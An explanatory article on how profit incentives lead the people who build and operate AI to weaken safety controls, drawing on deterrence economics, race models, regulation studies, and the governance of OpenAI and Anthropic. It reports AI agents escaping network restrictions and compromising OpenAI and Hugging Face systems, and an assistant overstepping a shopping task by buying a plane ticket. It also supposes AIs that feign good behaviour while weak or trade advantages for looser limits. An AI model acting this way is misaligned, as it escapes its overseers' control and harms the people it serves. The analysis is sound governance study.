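# Governing the people who build and operate advanced AI when profit works against safety controls

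## Why do technical controls on AI depend on the people who run them?

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules, contracts and institutions that people use to steer how others build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Part of it concerns how to keep the people in charge of an AI system from removing its safety measures when they could make money by doing so. Older industries have the same problem, but an AI safety measure is often a piece of software or a paragraph in a company document, so removing it can take very little time and leave nothing for an outsider to see.

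A *technical control* is a measure that engineers build into an AI system, its software or its hardware to prevent harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon, a monitor that flags suspicious use, a limit on who may access the system, and a lock that stops a chip from working under forbidden conditions. The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model and decides on its release. An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs an AI system or builds a service on it, such as a bank with a chatbot. The developer's own staff are also operators when they run their model. A *third party* is anyone else who can affect a control, such as an investor, a customer, a chip dealer or a government. To *bypass* a control is to make it ineffective, whether by switching it off, rewriting the rule behind it or getting round it from outside.

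Most of the debate concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The leading developers publish *safety frameworks*, which state which dangers the company tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. California requires large frontier developers to publish them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that a framework usually defines capability thresholds and commits the developer to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. The paper argues that these frameworks mostly address the risk of the model misbehaving, so developers secure the model but leave the wider system unsafe. This criticism is a little harsh, since the frameworks also place duties on developers and deployers, as the paper acknowledges, but someone at the company has to carry out those duties.

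*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between technical and institutional control of AI. It defines technical control as whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, and institutional control as whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. An off switch may work, but whether an engineer may press it without asking the sales department, and keep their job afterwards, depends on institutional control.

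### One model from training to use

Training a frontier model means running a program over a very large body of text and other data, on thousands of specialised chips, to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is useful. The weights are stored in a set of computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the filters and monitors on the developer's own service, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer therefore has to decide who can access the files. Tight limits slow down researchers who need the weights for their daily work, and a business partner may want a copy on its own machines. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong information security around weights to keep reckless actors from stealing and deploying unsafe systems. But weights can also leave the developer without theft,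 if management hands them over or publishes them.

Before release, the developer tests the model against the thresholds in its framework. People choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, and judge whether an ambiguous result crosses a threshold. If they decide it does, the release may have to wait for stronger safeguards while a competitor launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may already have made it inevitable.

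Once the model is on sale, a filter screens users' requests and might block those for software that breaks into computers. A firm that tests its clients' defences has a legitimate use for such software and will pay for it, so the developer grants the firm an exemption. The exemption may be reasonable, but someone has to check that the customer is what it claims to be and remember to end the exemption when the contract ends. Both tasks cost money, and the first may annoy the customer.

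Monitoring depends on people more obviously, since an alert achieves nothing until somebody reads it and acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount an incident at the developer OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got past network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The incident only partly supports the paper's thesis that control is "not taken by AI but given away". The delay until July was a human failure, but the agents did take some control, in the sense that no human directed their individual steps.

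Finally, controls can apply to the chips that models run on. Governments restrict where the most powerful AI chips may go, and a chipmaker can in principle add a feature that reports a chip's location or disables the chip somewhere it is not allowed. The feature works only if the data centre's owner does not tamper with it and an official follows up when the reported location does not match the paperwork.

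When many people are involved, it can be unclear whose job a safeguard is. In an example from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a user tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this, and OpenAI uses the case to ask at which stage a safeguard would work best. But each party might be tempted to leave the safeguard to another, particularly if it is expensive.

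### Bostrom's two agency problems

Economists call the underlying difficulty a *principal-agent problem*. It is hard to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot see all they do. In a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives the example of a house buyer who has no time to look and hires an agent to view houses and negotiate. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent saw, and the agent, who wants the fee and will never live in the house, has a reason to do less than the buyer would like. Shareholders have the same problem with the managers of their company, and the classic remedies are to pay managers partly in shares and to monitor them.

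In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) identified two problems in any project to build a machine far more intelligent than people. The first is that the scientists and programmers may not act in the best interest of the project's sponsor, which could be anything from a single individual to humanity as a whole. The second, which he calls the control problem, is that the machine may harm the interests of the people running the project. He expected the first problem mainly during development and the second mainly once the machine was in operation.

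Bostrom observed that problems like the human one are common in economic and political life, and that people have many ways of dealing with them. He suggested guarding against a disloyal employee with background checks on key personnel, a good version-control system (software that records who changed which line of code) and several independent monitors and auditors. He thought the machine problem would need new techniques, because a machine capable of strategy could behave well while it was weak, so a record of good behaviour would prove little.

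He also saw that the ordinary remedies might fail because they add staff, complicate hiring and hinder creative work. A project on a tight budget, or in a close winner-take-all race, "may skimp on procedural safeguards", with potentially catastrophic results. In a note, he adds that the problem recurs on many levels. A government department may follow the letter but not the spirit of its leader's instructions, and its scientific contractors may have agendas of their own. The director of a laboratory may worry that a technician could slip in at night and change the machine's goal from serving humanity to serving the technician.

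The judgement is right about the kind of problem, since nothing about an AI company makes its staff a new sort of agent. It is less convincing as reassurance, because Bostrom's remedies suit a sponsor who wants the safeguards kept. Version control will expose a technician who secretly tampers with the code, but it does nothing about an owner who orders the tampering, because the technician who obeys is then a loyal employee. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls the extreme case the "bad principal problem", in which malicious actors have powerful AI systems that serve them faithfully. In the commercial case, which is milder and probably much more common, the owner means no harm but accepts more risk than the public would. For that case the paper suggests licensing, which would let a regulator block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept.

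If the sponsor is humanity as a whole, as Bostrom allows, most of the standard controls are unavailable, because the public cannot vet a developer's staff or dismiss its managers. At most laboratories today, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Developers' interests also differ from the public's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study drawing on 272 experts, includes the argument that developers could gain trillions of dollars from very powerful AI while bearing no liability for the deaths it might cause among everyone else.

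Two of Bostrom's other assumptions have held up poorly. Exemptions and monitoring need attention for as long as a model is in service, so the human problem does not fade when development ends. The close race, which he treated as a special circumstance, now looks normal for the industry. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest frontier laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

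The machine problem already exists in a modest form, without superintelligence. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to agents that companies have already built, which navigate the internet and carry out tasks for their users. Both of Bostrom's problems therefore arise in the same companies at the same time, and a solution to one can fail because of the other. For example, Bostrom discussed tripwires, which are tests or detectors that shut a project down if the AI shows, say, a dangerous new ability. They closely resemble the thresholds in today's safety frameworks. Bostrom thought tripwires useful but, as Danaher reports, he noted that developers could grow impatient with one that kept interrupting their progress, and might undermine it.

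### Why creators might let an AI go

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a 2018 chapter, argues that the creators of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities across the board) might release it voluntarily, or even put it in charge of a large corporation. Much writing on AI risk assumes instead that developers will try to keep an AI confined and that it will try to escape. Sotala lists economic benefit or competitive pressure first among the possible reasons for release, followed by criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical reasons, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperate circumstances, such as being otherwise close to death.

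These motives are conceivable, but Sotala does not estimate how often each would occur. The economic motive still belongs first on the list because it does not require an unusual person. Few people are terrorists, and few would be both dying and in control of an AGI, but any company in a contested market faces competitive pressure. That pressure can also spread. A startup has less to lose than an established company if an AI with wide powers malfunctions, and a startup that took the risk and succeeded would push the established company to follow. Large losses do not always deter firms, either. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, and financial companies went on trusting algorithms with enormous sums. Profit probably also adds to the confidence listed later, since people who gain from a release have a reason to find the evidence of safety convincing.

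Sotala adds a case in which an AI officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so the AI is in charge even though it is still confined. More generally, an AI system could itself offer its operator an advantage in return for looser limits.

One response is to make controls compulsory by law. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) broadly favoured regulation but said it needs support among the people it regulates. The rules may prove ineffective if developers follow only the letter of the law while privately regarding the rules as a nuisance and the fears behind them as overblown. They wrote that persuading governments might not be enough, and that the much larger group of people working in the field may need persuading too.

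That worry was reasonable at a time when, as they also noted, mainstream academic opinion did not consider AGI a serious threat. Opinion inside the companies has since changed considerably. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the developer Anthropic and in 2026 put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, yet stayed at the company. People in the industry can evidently share the fear and keep building AI, so the agreement about the danger that Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped for does not by itself remove the commercial reasons to interpret a rule narrowly.

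### Three kinds of bypass

The people around a control can defeat it in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they leave different traces.

The simplest way for a control to fail is that its owner, meaning whoever has authority over it, switches it off. For example, a company might use an AI agent to answer customer complaints, with a monitor that checks each reply before it goes out. The check adds a few seconds, and in the busy season the company turns the monitor off because it judges that the delay is worse for business than the risk of getting caught. This breaks the rule that requires a monitor. The system's logs may show the day and hour it was turned off, so an inspector with access to them could find out.

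A developer that can rewrite its own safety rules may be able to avoid them without breaching them. For example, a developer might promise stronger protection for the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If a new model reaches that level before the protection is ready, the company can amend the document to raise the threshold and release the model on schedule. Every employee will have complied with the rules in force, and an auditor who checks the company's conduct against the current text will find no violation. Only someone who kept the old version and has standing to object to the change can challenge it. If the rules are worded loosely, the company may not even need to amend them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) makes this case in its title.

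Outsiders can also get around a control, and an owner who profits from this has less reason to prevent it than one who is harmed by it. For example, a dealer might sell restricted chips to a buyer in a permitted country, knowing that the buyer will send them on to a forbidden one. The chipmaker hasn't switched off any control and may have followed every rule, but it has made a sale, so it has little reason to look closely at where the chips end up. A developer has a strong reason to protect its model weights from thieves, because it loses something valuable if they are copied.

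Some cases will involve both an owner switching off a control and an outsider getting round it. For example, a developer might exempt a customer from a filter without much checking, and the customer might turn out to be a front for someone else, who has then avoided a filter that still applies to every other account.

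## When does it pay to break or weaken a safety rule?

A company tempted to bypass a control can compare what it would gain with what it would risk. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's analysis of lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, he assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and resources another way. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies.

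### The deterrence condition

Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the offender's satisfaction from a given income. For a firm that cares only about money, U is the sum itself, so the expression reduces to Y − p × f. The term p × f is the *expected penalty*.

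A firm compares this with what it would earn by obeying. Let G be the extra profit from breaking the rule, F the fine, and L any other losses that the firm expects from the breach, such as lawsuits or departing customers. The firm complies when

p × F + L > G

which means that the probability of punishment has to exceed (G − L) / F.

Suppose a developer can launch a model early by skipping a required safety test, the early launch is worth $500 million, and L is zero. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the probability of punishment would have to exceed 500 to deter the developer, which is impossible. Even a regulator who caught every offender would take back only 0.2 per cent of the gain, so the fine would amount to a small fee for launching early. Only other losses of more than $499 million could make the developer wait.

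Now let the maximum fine be 3 per cent of annual turnover, for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The fine is $1.5 billion and the required probability falls to one third. If the developer also expects to lose $200 million in business, 20 per cent is enough. (California's law on frontier AI has a cap of the smaller kind, and the European Union's AI Act has one of the larger kind.)

A one-third chance of punishment is harder to reach than it may sound, because p covers every step between the breach and the payment. If a regulator discovers half of all breaches and wins half of the resulting cases, p is only 25 per cent, and the developer in the example launches early. The usual fine is also below the maximum. If regulators tend to ask for a third of the maximum, the developer pays $500 million, which would only cancel the gain even if punishment were certain.

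Becker showed why a government might prefer large fines to many inspectors. Catching offenders uses up public money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them enormously. But Becker mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A low cap on fines rules out the policy, and in the $1 million case no number of inspectors can make up for the cap.

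If the law only holds a developer to the current text of its safety framework, the expected penalty for rewriting that framework is zero, and only L deters the developer from doing so. A company that can either rewrite the framework or break it therefore expects to lose less by rewriting it.

### Harm that falls on other people

Becker did not think society should prevent every offence. He subtracted the offender's gain from the harm to everybody else and also counted the cost of enforcement. By that standard, an early launch that hurt nobody might be worth tolerating. But the firm makes a different calculation, which can leave out the harm to others. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*, and Becker regarded crimes as one class of activities that cause it.

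To continue the illustration, suppose that skipping the test adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the $500 million value of the early launch, so society loses overall. But if the accident would cost the developer itself only $10 billion, the developer's expected loss is $100 million and the early launch is still profitable. A firm that is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes, faces this smaller expected loss even when the courts hold it fully liable.

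The temptation to break a safety rule can grow with the number of firms. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, draws on an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling in which each firm that cuts corners gains a fixed amount and causes a fixed harm that all firms share equally. If the gain is $500 million and the harm is $2 billion, each firm's share of the harm in a three-firm industry is about $667 million, so cutting corners doesn't pay. With ten firms, the share falls to $200 million and it does. All ten firms can reason this way and end up worse off than if none had cut corners. The argument depends on the harm being shared, so it weakens if customers or courts can trace an accident to the firm that caused it.

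### What rivals add to the gain

So far the $500 million has been a fixed number, but much of it may depend on what competitors do. A developer with no rivals loses three months of sales if it waits three months. If a rival is about to launch, the developer could permanently lose customers by waiting that long.

Experimenters have turned this into a simple game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe company advances one step and pays a cost, while an unsafe one advances one and a half steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company ahead at the end wins a prize. Unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the other company does. Its only drawback is a growing risk that the company choosing it will suffer a setback. Over nine rounds, a company that is always safe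 falls four and a half steps behind one that is always unsafe. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states the result of one such experiment with human participants.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) use a related model to locate a "dilemma zone", in which the companies would be better off if all were safe but each chooses not to be. The zone is wide when the prize is large and nobody checks on the companies. If skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast, the companies as a group do better with safety once the risk of disaster passes one third, but the model predicts that they will settle on safety only once the risk passes about 78 per cent. These figures count only the companies' own payoffs, and counting harm to the public as well would make the zone wider.

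### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

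A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In business terms, e is roughly the share of the prize that a company loses by coming second. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilful rival by dropping its own precautions.

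Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. It also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because each team wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ / (e × n). Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, unless μ is so large that all of them choose complete safety.

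In the other two cases each team knows either its own capability or everybody's. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

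Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, not even their own. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. However, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

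The model is weak evidence that AI companies should keep secrets from one another, because each team in it chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms respond to each other over time, and its results mostly favour openness. Each firm can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but they hold back without any government telling them to when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

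Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about firms that can stop only once and cannot restart. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news does not always help, because firms that trust each other only moderately may each be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. The disagreement with Armstrong and his colleagues is largely about the kind of information involved. Knowing how strong a rival is can frighten a company into cutting corners, while seeing that the rival has slowed down can make it safe to slow down too.

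Later theory is consistent with the 2013 model on the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, it puts more of those resources into speed.

The 2013 model makes strong assumptions. Only one team can win, precautions always slow a team down, and no regulator, customer or court can punish a careless team. The model also assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so no team can profit from an accident that ruins only outsiders. This gives the teams more reason to be careful than real companies may have, yet they still take large risks. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help, such as reducing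 how much a team loses by finishing second.

### When safety is good for business

Many companies sell safety. A bank does not want a chatbot that insults its clients, and a developer whose model behaves reliably can charge the bank more. If this effect is strong enough, G may be negative, and a profit-seeking firm will keep its controls without the threat of punishment.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this happens. In Tsoy's setup, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. The agencies may add more safety training before they compete for customers.

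In the basic model, only the agencies bear the reputational damage and regulatory penalties that follow accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer AI model saves the agencies money and the provider can take part of that saving in higher fees. Because it gets only part, it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies as a group would gladly pay it to invest more, but bargaining separately over fees does not produce that payment.

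Competition among the agencies raises spending on safety, the opposite of its effect in the race models. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a cut in one firm's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the whole industry. Most of the difference comes from business taken from rivals.

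This is a real argument against the view that competition always erodes safety, but firms can spend more than the profit-maximising amount on safety and still spend too little to protect the public. Tsoy also finds that competition can lower total safety investment by reducing firms' profits. The analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, with good audits and fines large enough that every firm obeys. In the deterrence condition, this means p × F is always big enough, which it was not in the $1 million example.

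Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, which become rarer as developers add training data. This limits where the argument applies. Paying customers who get bad legal advice complain or leave, but a filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects people who have no contract with anyone involved, and the travel agency's customers would not notice if it were removed.

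In Tsoy's model, extra safety training costs money but never delays the product or makes it less useful, whereas in the race models safety always takes time. Training a chatbot to avoid false statements is close to Tsoy's case, and holding back a finished AI model until its weights are secure is close to the race models. Commercial pressure should therefore be strongest against controls that delay a launch or turn away paying users, and weakest against those that customers can see working.

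### How a weak rule can reduce safety

If markets do not supply enough safety, a government can set a minimum. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a minimum can make a product less safe than no rule at all. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can invest in performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The developer invests first, and the specialist can then improve on the performance and safety the developer has reached.

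In the simplest example, the two parties share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each party's cost is the square of its contribution to safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose that the law bars the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the developer can now cut its own contribution to zero, because the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless. This saves the developer 0.0625 in costs. Safety drops to 0.4, and the developer loses 0.05, its half of the lost revenue. The developer therefore gains, while the specialist does all the safety work for a less safe product. By the same arithmetic, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its contribution, and a minimum above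 0.5 raises safety until it becomes too expensive for the specialist to stay in the market.

A minimum safety level can therefore backfire only if it is at or below the level the market would reach by itself and applies to the specialist, either alone or together with a weaker duty on the developer. It cannot backfire where the market would provide no safety at all, because there is then no safety to lose. Laufer and his colleagues prove that some backfiring rule exists whenever costs are quadratic and both parties would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Letting the parties renegotiate their shares of the revenue does not remove the problem.

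The same model also supports stricter rules. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each party earns 0.25 after costs instead of 0.1875. Both would have liked to invest more in safety, but neither could rely on the other to do its share until the law required it.

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and his co-authors' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and bargaining among the downstream firms. The effect is therefore possible and worth checking for when drafting a law, but it may not be common. Both models also assume that firms obey the rules. If enforcement is imperfect, the weak rule could do more damage, because a developer might cut its own safety work, expecting the specialist to make up the difference, and the specialist might then find it profitable to break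 the rule.

### Reputation, staff and conviction

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker with one aim, and they leave out or simplify several things that may restrain a real company.

Tsoy's model includes reputation only as a cost that follows an accident. A company can also lose customers when the public learns that it switched off a safeguard, even if no accident followed. This loss belongs in L and can be large, but like a regulator's penalty, it depends on discovery. If exposure would cost a developer $1 billion in business and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is $100 million, far less than the $500 million gain in the earlier example.

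None of the models includes employees. A developer that abandons a safeguard may lose researchers who joined because they cared about safety, and they will be hard to replace if rivals want the same people. Staff can also delay a bypass by refusing to carry it out. But employees who own shares profit from an early launch, and people who think the technology very dangerous sometimes stay, as Hubinger did at Anthropic. Whether staff loyalty discourages a bypass or makes it easier probably depends on whether they are loyal to the safeguard or to the company.

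Becker allowed for conscience. In his equation, the number of offences depends on the probability of punishment, its size, and a catch-all term for other influences, including willingness to commit an illegal act. He thought education, for example, might make people more law-abiding. But the theory takes this willingness as given and cannot predict when an executive will turn down $500 million on principle.

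Executives' beliefs could lead them to show restraint. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it. In their later model, firms that cared about the losses to society would find it easier to slow down together. But fear of AI can also speed up a race. An executive who believes that a rival would handle the technology recklessly has a moral as well as a commercial reason to develop it first. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, that belief amounts to high enmity, and higher enmity leads every team to take fewer precautions.

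## Can a company's legal structure restrain its investors and managers?

Executives' beliefs can work for or against caution, and executives get replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to build restraint into their legal structures by giving people who do not profit from a launch the power to choose or dismiss those who do. How well this works depends on who can dismiss the managers and who can sue them. Even an undisputed legal power can prove useless, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

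### Who can dismiss and who can sue

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders who think the directors have breached their duty to the company can sue them on its behalf. But directors do not have to choose the most profitable option every time, because courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, rarely second-guess a decision that well-informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake in it. An ordinary board can therefore turn down a profitable but dangerous product, though the shareholders may elect a different board the next year.

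A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get.

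By default, shareholders in a public benefit corporation still elect the directors. Under Delaware's statute, they are also the only people who can sue over how the board balances profit against its public purpose, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. A person injured by an AI system can sue over the injury but cannot sue the board for neglecting its public purpose. This structure therefore gives cautious directors some protection from their shareholders but does very little to restrain directors who are not cautious.

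A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and if it controls a company, they choose that company's directors too. Investors can share the company's profits without having any say over who runs it. If the nonprofit's directors misuse charitable assets, the state's attorney general is the main person who can sue.

Guardians of this kind can cause an owner a lot of trouble, but the owner may still be able to sell a business to escape their control. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's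 objection, and the ice cream stayed on sale. The guardians kept all their rights but could no longer use them to control that business. A critic of the arrangement therefore overstated their power in telling Fortune (2026) that they "could do whatever they wanted", whatever the damage to Unilever.

### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019, its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and staff could share in its profits up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

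OpenAI's cap on investors' returns probably did little to restrain anyone's conduct. A person who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, and until then each extra dollar of profit was worth as much to them as it would have been without the cap. The gain from cutting a corner, as it enters the deterrence condition, therefore stayed almost the same. The cap did affect who would own the fortune if OpenAI ever made an enormous one.

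The real restraint was the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, even if investors lost everything. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and far more later, had no board seat.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, as most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

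OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave. No court had overturned their decision to fire Altman, and no investor had outvoted them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft, according to Fortune. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and it already supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could have continued their work there with fairly little interruption.

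The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI paid them partly in interests in its future profits. Investors were preparing to buy some of these interests at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Nobody can say how many employees signed out of loyalty, how many out of fear for their work and how many for the money. But a company gives its staff a stake so that they will care about its success, and here the stake gave them a reason to side with the manager against the board that was supposed to restrain him.

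If the directors had let OpenAI collapse, the same people would have built the same technology inside Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. So a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to give in. The board controlled the legal entity, but most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could resign, and in computing power that belonged to another company.

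The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safeguard. Fortune describes the dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns, but an independent review that OpenAI commissioned found a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety had not driven the decision. The board also gave the staff very little explanation. It might have kept more support if it had been able to point to a particular safeguard that Altman had removed.

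### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI still needed capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December 2024, it proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

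OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, removing the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can order the company to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

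The rule on safety questions is stricter than the one for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the mission against profit, and stricter than the balancing duty Anthropic describes in its filing. But somebody has to decide what counts as a safety question, and a launch date that leaves two weeks for testing can easily look like a scheduling matter. Almost the same people sat on both boards after the recapitalisation, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves.

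Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had also sued to stop the change, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion before trial, and OpenAI completed it while the suit was pending. The attorneys general had more success because the law charges them with protecting charitable assets, and OpenAI could hardly restructure with both of them opposed. Musk owned a competing AI developer, which made it easy to discount his suit as a commercial attack. Private enforcement may generally have this problem, since few people other than a rival have both the money and the motive to fight a large developer over its charitable purpose.

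In September 2026, OpenAI decided to delay its own share offering, so its conditions have not yet had to withstand the demands of public shareholders.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several people who used to work there told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group had left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The founders made the company a public benefit corporation rather than putting a nonprofit in charge, and later added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with the power to choose some of the company's directors.

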